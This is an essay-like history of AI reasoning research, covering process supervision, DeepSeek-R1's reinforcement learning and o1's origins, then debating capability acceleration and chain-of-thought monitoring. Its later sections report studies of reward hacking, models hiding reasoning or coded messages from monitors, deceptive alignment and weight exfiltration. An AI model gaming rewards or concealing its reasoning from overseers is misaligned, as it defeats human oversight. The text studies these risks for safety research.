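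The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. The researchers ran a second one with smaller models, training every reward model on the same solutions and using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision again did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier DeepMind comparison was nearly even because it used too few step labels. They base this on their own results, in which a small amount of process supervision also did no better than a large amount of outcome supervision.

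The researchers at both companies gave safety as a reason to prefer process supervision. Uesato and colleagues argued that it selects for steps people can understand, which may help them notice when a system gets good results by deceptive or unethical means. They also argued that it removes an incentive to tamper with the feedback. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could raise that reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences does not increase the assistant's reward. The experiments did not test these arguments. The researchers expected the difference to be smaller in mathematics, where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well produce a high rating. They also warned that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent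 its internal reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues gave similar reasons and added that process supervision was safer and also gave better results. Safety methods sometimes make a system less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax, and a company under competitive pressure may refuse to accept it. Lightman and colleagues said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, and they hoped that this would lead more developers to adopt it.

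Their experiments support this claim within narrow limits. They acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The experiments also tested only how well a reward model chooses between finished solutions, and one that chooses well may fail when another model is trained for a long time to maximise its scores. The measure of performance also left out the work of labelling. A program can check the answers in MATH with very little effort, while people had to read the steps.

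Process supervision in this form depended on the prompting research, which had made it normal for a model to write its steps in plain language. Process supervision added a way to judge those steps and use the judgements in training.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the details of its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public account of how to train such a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, and R1, a more polished model for the public, trained in several stages.

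R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Each training question came with an instruction to think through the problem and then answer it, with the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. This instruction closely resembles "Let's think step by step", the sentence Kojima and colleagues had used to get GPT-3 to reason.

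The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using the marked sections. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so the model could reason in any way that led to right answers.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm gave each attempt a score called its advantage:

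A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25, ignoring the reward for format. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is nearly +4, so a rare success on a hard question counts for much more than one of many successes on an easy question. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model has no difference to learn from. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of about the same size to estimate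 how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation.

GRPO resembles STaR in that the model writes chains, a program checks the answers, and the successful chains become more likely. Unlike STaR, GRPO also learns from failures and needs no worked examples. DeepSeek ran it on a much larger scale, with a base model of 671 billion weights (37 billion active for each token) and 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each.

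DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. According to the revised paper, the model's accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking a majority vote among 16 chains, the method of Wang and colleagues, raised it to 86.7%.

The chains grew steadily longer during training, until the model was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens to explore a problem. The reward didn't depend directly on length, but longer chains more often ended in right answers, so the model learned to write more. It began to check its work, try other approaches and go back over earlier steps, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek's engineers also influenced the growth. When they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after 8,200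 steps, both chain length and accuracy jumped.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents these habits as something the model developed for itself, and the reinforcement learning did not include any examples of checking or backtracking. But the pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code with written reasoning, and some of its web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or brings out ability the model already gained in pretraining.

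### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

DeepSeek decided against process supervision, although it seemed a natural fit for this kind of training because it shows which step went wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that reward models, whether they judge outcomes or steps, are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained earns a high reward without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to close each loophole would also take more computation and complicate the process.

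According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of the paper gave more detail about an early attempt that failed. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned model of step quality "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

Later experiments support this. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a small model trained with rewards from a process reward model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, which the reward model scored highly. With a different process reward model, the reward hacking started later, and the small model wrote one reasoning step and then stopped. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that step-level rewards help a model learn which parts of a solution mattered but are risky as the main reward.

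So the negative alignment tax that OpenAI's researchers had reported did not carry over to this setting. A process reward model is useful for choosing among solutions that another model has already written. But long training against the reward model gives the other model thousands of chances to find the reward model's mistakes, whereas a program that compares two numbers leaves far less to exploit. Outcome supervision won, although the researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had considered it less safe than process supervision.

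R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the next stage trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, including many unrelated to reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning used reward models to make the answers more helpful and less harmful, but DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

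The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. It did consistently worse when its prompt contained worked examples, so DeepSeek advised users to state the problem without them. The eight examples that Wei and colleagues used to demonstrate chain-of-thought prompting would have hindered R1.

### Where o1 came from

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that announced o1 on 12 September 2024, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought more productively. It learned to notice and correct mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one was not working. Its accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time.

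In the post's AIME results, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one chain per problem. A majority vote among 64 chains, which is self-consistency, raised o1's score to 83%. Ranking 1,000 chains with a learned scoring function, which does the same job as the verifiers and reward models of 2021 to 2023, raised it to 93%. In competitive programming, o1 placed in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. However, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released, on some ordinary writing tasks.

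OpenAI also presented the chain of thought as an advance in safety, because developers could read the model's reasoning and because a model that reasoned explicitly about its safety rules followed them more reliably. On one set of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users, partly for competitive reasons.

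The post does not describe the reward, the training questions or the algorithm. Public knowledge of o1's history comes mostly from interviews and press reports, which trace it to OpenAI's mathematics team, MathGen. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the process-supervision paper, joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on this team. He introduced that research while describing his work there in a 2023 OpenAI talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*. The technology news site TechCrunch reported in *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025) that people consider MathGen "instrumental" to OpenAI's reasoning models.

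Chen Wei-ting (陳韋廷), summarising a TechCrunch report for the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, dates the breakthrough to 2023, when OpenAI combined language models, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. All Global News, in a rewrite of the same report, adds that OpenAI then set up a team called "Agents" under the researcher Daniel Selsam, whose work contributed to o1. Both are second-hand accounts of what sources told one reporter, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documents.

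OpenAI's credits for o1 give firmer support. They list 21 people as foundational to the reasoning research, including Jason Wei, who was first author on the chain-of-thought paper, and four of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*: Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever. Cobbe had also led the 2021 work on verifiers that introduced GSM8K. Selsam is on the list too, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* thanks him for help with its training data.

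According to o1's credits, people who had worked on prompting, verifiers and process supervision went on to build it. They presumably used what they had learned, but this is an inference. It is also an inference that o1's rewards came mainly from checked answers. The evidence is that the model improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, and that DeepSeek later reached a similar AIME score with rewards for checked answers.

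It is unknown whether OpenAI rewarded o1 for individual reasoning steps. The team had the expertise and the labels to do so, but OpenAI said that it must not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" into the chain of thought, because that could stop the chain from showing what the model was really thinking. This rules out rewarding steps for looking acceptable but still permits rewarding correct mathematics. R1-Zero shows that results of this kind don't require step-level rewards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI used them.

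The published motives are mixed as well. The process-supervision paper has a section on its benefits for alignment, but when Lightman described MathGen's early work to TechCrunch, he said, "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning". The two aims are compatible, and the paper claimed a negative alignment tax, meaning that one method could serve both. The record does not show how much each aim influenced OpenAI's decision to fund the work.

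o1 also drew on a tradition outside language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the introduction to an interview with three of its developers, the investment firm describes o1 as the most general merger so far of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players. Brown himself is better known for reinforcement learning than for language models. On this account, prompting research supplied the text in which the model reasons, and game-playing research supplied much of the method for improving it.

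When o1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison suggested in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* thinking of the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. That describes the form of their output well but explains little about the effect of training. R1-Zero is a cleaner test of that effect than o1, because DeepSeek used the same instruction to reason throughout. With that instruction and no further training, the model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning, together with the longer chains it produced, raised this to 77.9%.

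Models soon reasoned for much longer. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. According to the introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with the team behind the model, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, reasoning time grew from a tenth of a minute to about 100 minutes within a year.

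By late 2026 the leading models generally use trained reasoning for programming, scientific questions and long tasks with software tools, as well as mathematics. The training signal is still clearest where a program can check the result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in tasks with many actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome of the whole task.

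## Did this research speed up AI? The two cases

Reasoning models grew out of prompting research, but somebody else might have found the same method a few months later without it. The two sides disagree about how much earlier the research made these models arrive, which is called its counterfactual acceleration. Both have to argue from indirect evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

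### The case that it did

Several writers have made parts of the argument that this research sped up AI, but none of them puts the whole of it together. Reconstructed from the parts, it has five premises:

1. People who studied how language models behave found that the models reasoned better when they wrote out steps.
2. Publication turned this from a trick known to enthusiasts into common knowledge among AI researchers.
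3. Researchers then used written steps as training data, and later as a target for reinforcement learning.
4. The resulting reasoning models account for much of the progress AI has made since.
5. Without the research, all this would have happened later.

Hardly anyone disputes that people found the ability to reason step by step by studying model behaviour. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares it to a student writing out the working in a maths test, and notes that it did not come to light until months after the public began using GPT-3. He treats it as a case of users drawing out an important behaviour that the developers did not know about, a kind of surprise that no known evaluation method can rule out. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes it as a sign that developers may be unable to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.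 If OpenAI did not know what its model could do, the ability would have stayed hidden until somebody looked for it. But Bowman and Matuschak are concerned with how well anyone can know what a model can do, and neither claims that finding the ability sped up AI.

The players' posts had made the trick known to GPT-3 enthusiasts in 2020. Wei and colleagues gave other researchers a much better reason to use it by comparing prompts with and without written-out steps on large sets of questions. After Kojima and colleagues reduced the method to one sentence, anyone with access to a large model could try it in a minute. The Google team behind self-consistency was already reusing Wei's eight examples two months after the paper came out. STaR, which trained a model on its own successful chains, appeared the same month, but it is weaker evidence of influence. Two months is a short time to plan, run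 and write up such a project, so Zelikman and colleagues may well have started before Wei's paper came out.

Gwern gives the most direct support for the premise about training. In *NN Inner Monologue* he reports that training models on datasets generated by step-by-step prompting had become standard by 2023, and he credits this practice with large capability gains. He doesn't say how long other methods would have taken to produce the same gains.

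Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that developers train every reasoning model to write a chain of thought. Even Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute researcher who has studied the "surface-level" shortcuts that models take, begins her summary of the evidence in the article with "It works. It improves things." That establishes a benefit, but the premise that reasoning models account for *much* of later progress is harder to show. Over the same years, developers also used more computation, better data and more software tools, all of which help reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closest to isolating the effect, but its gain on competition mathematics is due to reinforcement learning at least as much as to the written steps. Crediting that gain to prompting research assumes that nobody would have tried such training without knowing what prompting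 had shown.

The last premise has the least support. None of these writers argues that the method would have come much later without the people who found it, and Gwern's account suggests that it would not have. He stresses that people rediscovered it repeatedly, first at EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, and then in several academic groups.

### Why understanding a model can make it more capable

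Researchers have asked more broadly whether work meant to make AI safe, or to understand it, also makes it more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for cases where work on a safety goal also improves a model's general capabilities. They count reasoning on typical problems as a general capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways of improving on a model A. Models B and C both do better than A on some measure of safety, but only C is also more capable in general. It is unclear whether C is safer than A overall, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. They therefore ask safety researchers to measure effects on both safety and general capability, and they recommend work that leads to models like B.

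They also answer the objection that safety researchers must improve capabilities such as reasoning to study some long-term problems. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can let others improve reasoning and use the results afterwards. They don't mention chain-of-thought prompting, though they published five months after Wei's paper. Their advice in that case would presumably have been for safety researchers to leave the work to others. But this advice relies on others doing the work anyway, and so does the argument that the research made little difference.

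In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) worry that working out how a network computes its output, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, makes the network easier to improve. A finding might improve models directly, give someone else the idea for an improvement, or provide a tool that speeds up capability research. They expect the danger to grow as the field gets better, since the tools most useful for safety will probably also be the most useful for capabilities. They add that nobody can take back a publication. They also note that a few findings have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

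Some people have welcomed the same connection. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, hoped better tools would let people design AI systems knowing why they work and how to improve them, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever raises the scores. Olah thought this would benefit safety, because designers would also better understand how their systems fail.

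In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but expected that, if it succeeded well enough to matter, it would seriously improve AI capabilities before it made AI safe. He argued that researchers should then share such findings only among people committed to not using them to advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point and thought it much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

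Soares, and Hobbhahn and Chan, were concerned with a different kind of research and don't mention chain of thought. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that interpretability work had inspired. One reason they wrote their post was H3, a language-model design from December 2022, which *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had studied induction heads, the parts of a transformer that spot a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it. Their work helped inspire H3's designers, who replaced attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. The computation needed to process n tokens grows in proportion to n log n with H3, rather than n² with attention, so doubling the length of the text slightly more than doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. A commenter who had discussed H3 with Hobbhahn replied that,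 as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

Chain-of-thought prompting had a far more direct effect than H3. It immediately raised scores on the largest models available, without a new design. But it is weak evidence for what these writers feared, that taking networks apart will speed up AI. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that most capability advances have come from high-level insights and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks, and the discovery of step-by-step prompting fits that description well. It better supports the simpler claim that finding out what a model can do may be enough to make it more capable in practice, even if nobody finds out how the model does it.

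### The case that it made little difference

People found chain-of-thought prompting quickly and more than once, which is the best reason to think it would have emerged anyway. AI Dungeon players had found it within about two months of GPT-3's announcement. Robertson reached a related method the same year from an idea about supervising AI, and Nye and colleagues started from the fact that a transformer does limited computation before each token.

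Removing one group delays a discovery less when more groups are searching for it, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose several groups search independently, each with the same steady chance of success, and each would take five years on average if it were alone. The average wait until the first of n groups succeeds is then 5/n years. Five groups take one year and four take a year and a quarter, so removing one of the five delays the discovery by three months. With two groups the wait is two and a half years, and removing one doubles it to five.

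There were fewer independent discoveries than a list of papers suggests. Reynolds and McDonell drew on what GPT-3's users had learned, and Kojima and colleagues were simplifying a method that Wei and colleagues had already published. Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, so some academics who "rediscovered" it may have already heard of it. The calculation also assumes that only one group drops out. Repeated discovery is good evidence that no single paper was necessary, but it can't show that the field would have reached the same point if nobody had studied how prompts affect models.

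Commenters on the post by Hobbhahn and Chan ran into the same ambiguity when they discussed Gwern's own influence. One had talked to deep-learning researchers who named Gwern as an influence, and concluded that he had substantially affected capability work without aiming to. Another doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. Someone replied that almost no individual does, but that norms about what everybody publishes might change the speed of capability progress by something like 10%. These numbers are guesses, and the commenters were not discussing step-by-step prompting, but there is a similar gap between the effect of Wei's paper and that of the whole line of research.

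The motives of the people involved also suggest that somebody else would have continued the work. Most of them wanted either higher scores or to know what the models could do, and several well-funded companies wanted the same things. Hendrycks and Mazeika call advancing general capabilities "obviously not neglected". There were also other ways to improve reasoning, such as the verifier Cobbe and colleagues had already trained. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* makes the general point that if people can easily find several ways to do something, giving them one more may not help them at all.

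The idea behind chain-of-thought prompting was familiar, so it was likely to occur to somebody soon. Teachers have always told pupils to show their working, and Ling and colleagues had trained a model to write rationales as early as 2017. But this argument is easy to overrate in hindsight. Somebody still had to test the idea on a large enough model and believe the result, and even OpenAI had not tried it when it published GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

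About eighteen months passed between the players' posts and the controlled comparison by Wei and colleagues. This delay may show that a public idea can have little effect until somebody demonstrates it properly, in which case Wei's paper mattered more than the many earlier discoveries would suggest. But the method began to help only at around 100 billion weights, and few laboratories had models that large in 2020. If most researchers were waiting for bigger models, when the method caught on depended mainly on when those models arrived, and much less on the paper.

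Laboratories might also have discovered step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning, without knowing about chain-of-thought prompting. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to train AlphaGo years before GPT-3, and a program could always check the answer to a sum. If a laboratory had rewarded a language model for correct answers, some of the model's attempts would have included written steps, because pretraining data contains many worked solutions. If those attempts had been correct more often, training would have made them more common.

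R1-Zero partly fits this story, because it learned without worked examples and its chains of thought grew longer in training. But DeepSeek instructed it to think before answering, and its pretraining data included some answers written by OpenAI's models. A cleaner test would take a base model trained only on text from before 2020 and reward it for right answers, with no instruction to reason. The model would also have to get enough answers right to learn from them, and GPT-2 got too few right in the STaR experiments.

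Bowman gives a more general reason to expect progress regardless. He argues that language models become more capable in predictable ways as companies spend more on them, even without new ideas aimed at particular abilities. OpenAI used roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as to train the first GPT, and the designs hardly differed. His argument is weaker for reasoning than for most abilities, because models that answered directly barely improved on hard arithmetic as they grew. Scale alone would have been a slow way to get the same result. But written steps did become useful as models grew, and companies were going to pay for larger models in any case.

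### Whether this was safety research at all

Another objection is that even if the research sped up AI, this doesn't reflect on safety or interpretability research. The people who developed step-by-step prompting were mostly not trying to make AI safe, and they didn't look inside the networks. On this view, it would be unfair to hold the results against people who study weights and activations or who work on keeping AI under control.

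The answer depends partly on how broadly one defines interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes informal studies that rely on intuition and rough experiments. It credits such work on attention with many fundamental improvements to language models, and gives the example of research on attention sinks, tokens that attract a great deal of attention whatever they mean. Wei and colleagues' experiments differ from this work because they varied only the prompt, while attention is a mechanism inside the network. A definition broad enough to cover their experiments would cover most experimental work on language models, making it useless for deciding who was responsible for which advances.

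So the objection works against blaming safety or interpretability researchers, because it defeats the conclusion that they caused whatever speed-up there was. But it doesn't refute any of the five premises, since none of them depends on who did the research or why. If the premises are true, studying how AI behaves made it more capable sooner, even if all the researchers cared only about test scores.

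That matters for safety researchers because some of them now do very similar work. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has to try many prompts because, as Bowman warns, a model that fails with one prompt may succeed consistently with another. Whatever the evaluator intends, a prompt that reveals a dangerous ability may also help people who just want the model to do more, though the evaluator can decide whether to publish it.

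### The part that safety did motivate

Some of the work had safety as a stated aim, so safety researchers may have contributed to a speed-up. Robertson's 2020 demonstration borrowed from Christiano's amplification, but hardly anyone noticed it, so its effect was probably negligible. Process supervision is the more serious case, because researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI gave safety as a reason for developing it.

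Hendrycks and Mazeika's distinction between models B and C separates the two main experiments quite well. In the DeepMind experiment by Uesato and colleagues, training on human-written steps made faulty reasoning less common but hardly changed the share of wrong answers. This looks like model B if sound reasoning counts as a measure of safety. But one could object that sound reasoning is itself a capability, which would make even this result mixed.

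The OpenAI experiment by Lightman and colleagues is nearer to model C, because process supervision also led to more correct answers. They called this a negative alignment tax, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would call it a capabilities externality. Lightman and colleagues measured the improvement in answers but only argued for the improvement in safety, so they fell short of the standard Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a year earlier, which was to measure both.

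This work probably wasn't necessary for reasoning models. DeepSeek reached scores like o1's without rewarding individual reasoning steps, and OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded them. The clearest link is that some people worked on both process supervision and o1. They might well have gained similar experience without a safety motive, since Lightman's team set out to improve mathematical reasoning. The safety-motivated work therefore probably contributed something to o1, but there is little evidence that OpenAI needed it.

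Most of the disagreement is about two factual questions. The first is whether prompting revealed a reasoning ability that the models already had or later training created most of it. If later training did, much less of the recent progress is due to prompting research. The second is how much later the same capabilities would have arrived without that research.

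## Did readable reasoning make up for the cost? The two cases

Research into step-by-step reasoning may have made AI more capable sooner, but it also led to models that write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. People who think this was a good trade say that overseers can now read what a model is planning. Others doubt that the text shows the model's real reasoning, or that companies will keep it readable for long. Some of these arguments predate reasoning models, and a few predate Wei's paper on chain-of-thought prompting.

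### Early hopes for visible thoughts

Before Wei and colleagues published their eight examples, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, already wanted models to show their thinking. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training a language model to write down its thoughts would make it easier to understand. The project would use text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon, the game whose players had found step-by-step prompting the year before. Authors would play the game's narrator and, as they wrote, record their thoughts about what had just happened, what each character knew and where the tension in the plot lay. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a hundred more. It expected each story to take a skilled author about two months, and a hundred stories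 to total 30 million words.

A model trained on these stories would write a thought and then use it to write the next passage. MIRI hoped that someone reading the thoughts could predict where the story was going, and that editing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. If the model isn't using a thought, editing it won't change the story, so such edits help test faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought states the factors that really produced the answer.

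Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on AI having readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence on whether such thoughts were possible. He also expected that the training might make models more capable, for instance at keeping a long story consistent. MIRI's policy was to do such work only if the benefit to safety outweighed the likely boost to capabilities, and to try it privately first. It did so in mid-2021 but made slow progress, then went public, partly because others were publishing similar work and partly because it expected the boost to be modest. So at least one organisation weighed the benefit of readable reasoning against the speed-up in capabilities before the main prompting results appeared. MIRI closed the project in May 2024, when anyone could already get a model to write out its steps with a one-sentence request.

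In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed a more direct use of chain-of-thought prompting in *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Researchers would have a model think aloud, and would then check its reasoning. This would work only if they could test whether a model relied on its written reasoning, build models that passed the test, and oversee what those models wrote. Automatic tools might, for example, block an action if the reasoning behind it showed deception or a plan to gain power. Lanham suggested giving models fewer layers, so that they could do less reasoning without writing it down.

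Lanham also considered training models to reason in ways that people approve of, but warned that this could teach them to hide their other reasoning, perhaps as coded messages in innocent-looking text. A commenter argued that an AI system might do enormous harm as a side effect of a large project without ever thinking about the people it harmed, so its reasoning would contain nothing to object to. Lanham replied that the proposal dealt only with reasoning people would disapprove of, and that other dangers would remain even if it succeeded.

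### Safer at the same level of ability

Paul Christiano, whose idea of amplification Robertson had borrowed in 2020, later made a broader argument for systems that reason in text. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) defended publishing what language models can and cannot do. Much of the post concerns language-model agents, which carry out a task by having a model write and act on a series of steps. He argued that, at a fixed level of capability, AI is safer when it relies more on such steps and less on larger models.

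Christiano gave several reasons. An agent of this kind takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so its developers don't have to specify a measurable target that it might learn to cheat. It can also reach a given level of ability with a smaller model, which he thought reduced the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while concealing aims of its own. People can also watch and intervene at more points when a task is split into parts they understand.

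In September 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down its progress about nine times, and each time a reader has a chance to notice the plan. A model with 1,000 layers could finish the plan before writing a word. If both models can do the same useful work, the smaller one with more written reasoning is the safer choice.

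Reasoning models don't fit Christiano's description perfectly, because developers train them on results. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted this in a comment on Christiano's post. He expected that the fastest way to build agents would be to use more end-to-end training, which rewards a whole system for its results, and he thought such agents would be hard to inspect. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. Habryka was closer to right about the method, since R1-Zero's large gains came from rewards for right answers. Christiano had also hoped that agents would become about as useful as people before serious cheating on rewards appeared, but in 2025 Korbak and colleagues cited several studies of models that exploited flaws in their reward functions. Christiano's first reason is therefore much weaker for today's models, though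 they still write steps that people can watch.

### Finding an ability early

Christiano's other argument concerns capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing models could show but nobody has yet drawn out. He compared it to dry tinder. If companies spend billions on larger models and very little on using them well, a small later investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Finding the easy improvements early speeds up progress now but leaves fewer for later, when investment is higher and the systems are more dangerous.

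This can be put as a small calculation. Let c be the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and let v be the value of a later day relative to a day now. Speeding up is worthwhile if

c × v > 1

Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 for improvements to agents, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He put v at about 2 for technical safety research, because people can learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones. The product of these two values is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If c is 0.9, speeding up is worthwhile once v exceeds about 1.1, but if c is 0.1, v has to exceed 10. Christiano thought v might be much higher for government policy, which tends to respond to what AI can already do.

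He was therefore ambivalent about faster progress on agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a safety strategy. He was much more confident about sharing information. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing what models can do are five to ten times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration, mainly because developers and governments that underestimate AI take too few precautions.

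Christiano did not apply the overhang argument to the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting, but it fits quite well. The method took almost no effort to use, and larger models gained more from it. If nobody had found it until models were far larger than PaLM, their scores might have jumped further, with less warning. It is harder to say whether slower progress later made up for any of the early speed-up. Christiano expected progress to slow once people had used up the easy improvements, while others argue that early success builds momentum. A commenter on his post pointed out that people who work on agents now will be better at building them later. The history of reasoning models gives some support to the momentum view, because prompting led to self-consistency, STaR and eventually reinforcement learning instead of exhausting the possible gains.

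### Why the text should be informative

Christiano wrote before laboratories had released models trained to reason at length. Two years later Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered whether the chains of these newer models were worth monitoring. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain can tell relevant facts about what the model is doing. The group gave two reasons to expect the chains to be monitorable.

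One reason a model's written reasoning can reveal its plans is necessity, because a transformer has to use the text as working memory on a hard enough task. Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms to involve such tasks, like planning a sophisticated cyberattack or secretly copying a model's own weights to another computer. The model would have to write down some of its plan, and by default people could understand it. But the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to stay inside the network while the harmless part appears in the text. Some dangerous actions may also need very little reasoning as people trust AI with more important work.

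The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to think aloud even when they don't need to. For example, a model about to cheat will often write "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues describe propensity as the less robust of the two reasons, because a model that learns someone is reading its chain may stop writing such remarks. They also admit that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the past success of monitoring. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls the argument from necessity more theoretical and the one from propensity more empirical, and says that models often fail to keep information out of their chains even when told to.

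By 2025 researchers had read chains of thought to catch models cheating, and to spot a model pretending to share its developers' aims before it had done anything harmful. They had also used the chains to find faulty tests, including some in which the model recognised that it was being tested.

### What training on results rewards

In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that reasoning models move away from this kind of openness. In Demski's view, when someone asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text it writes is in some sense how it reaches its answer. The training behind o1 rewards any text that leads to better answers. Sound reasoning can do this, but so can subtle habits of wording that steer the model without a reader noticing, and in principle the model could develop a private language. A commenter on Lanham's proposal had predicted this in 2022,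 arguing that a model trained on correct conclusions would come to pack more meaning into each word than people do.

Brandes, in *AGI with RL is bad news for safety*, agrees and adds that rewarding models for solving hard problems encourages them to plan ahead, which makes strategic deception more likely. Brandes has no such objection to prompting an ordinary language model to reason, because its training gives it no incentive to write misleading chains.

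Korbak and colleagues reach almost the opposite view when they compare prompted and trained chains. Developers train an ordinary model to sound helpful and harmless, and the same pressure shapes any chain it writes when prompted. A reasoning model rewarded only for its final answer has no direct incentive to make its chain look good, so the chain may reveal intentions that the model would conceal in its answer. Both views identify a real danger. Rewarding appearances may teach a model to conceal things, and the words in its chain may drift from their usual meanings if developers reward only results. Korbak and colleagues accept that much more training on results could make chains less legible. They also note that pressure on the answers can affect the chain, since largely the same weights produce both.

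Many researchers now worry that process supervision would favour reasoning that people merely approve of. This reverses much of the earlier safety case for it, which was that it would favour reasoning people could understand. Bowen Baker of OpenAI co-wrote both *Let's Verify Step by Step* and the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The 2025 paper still leaves open the possibility that some process supervision would make models safer overall.

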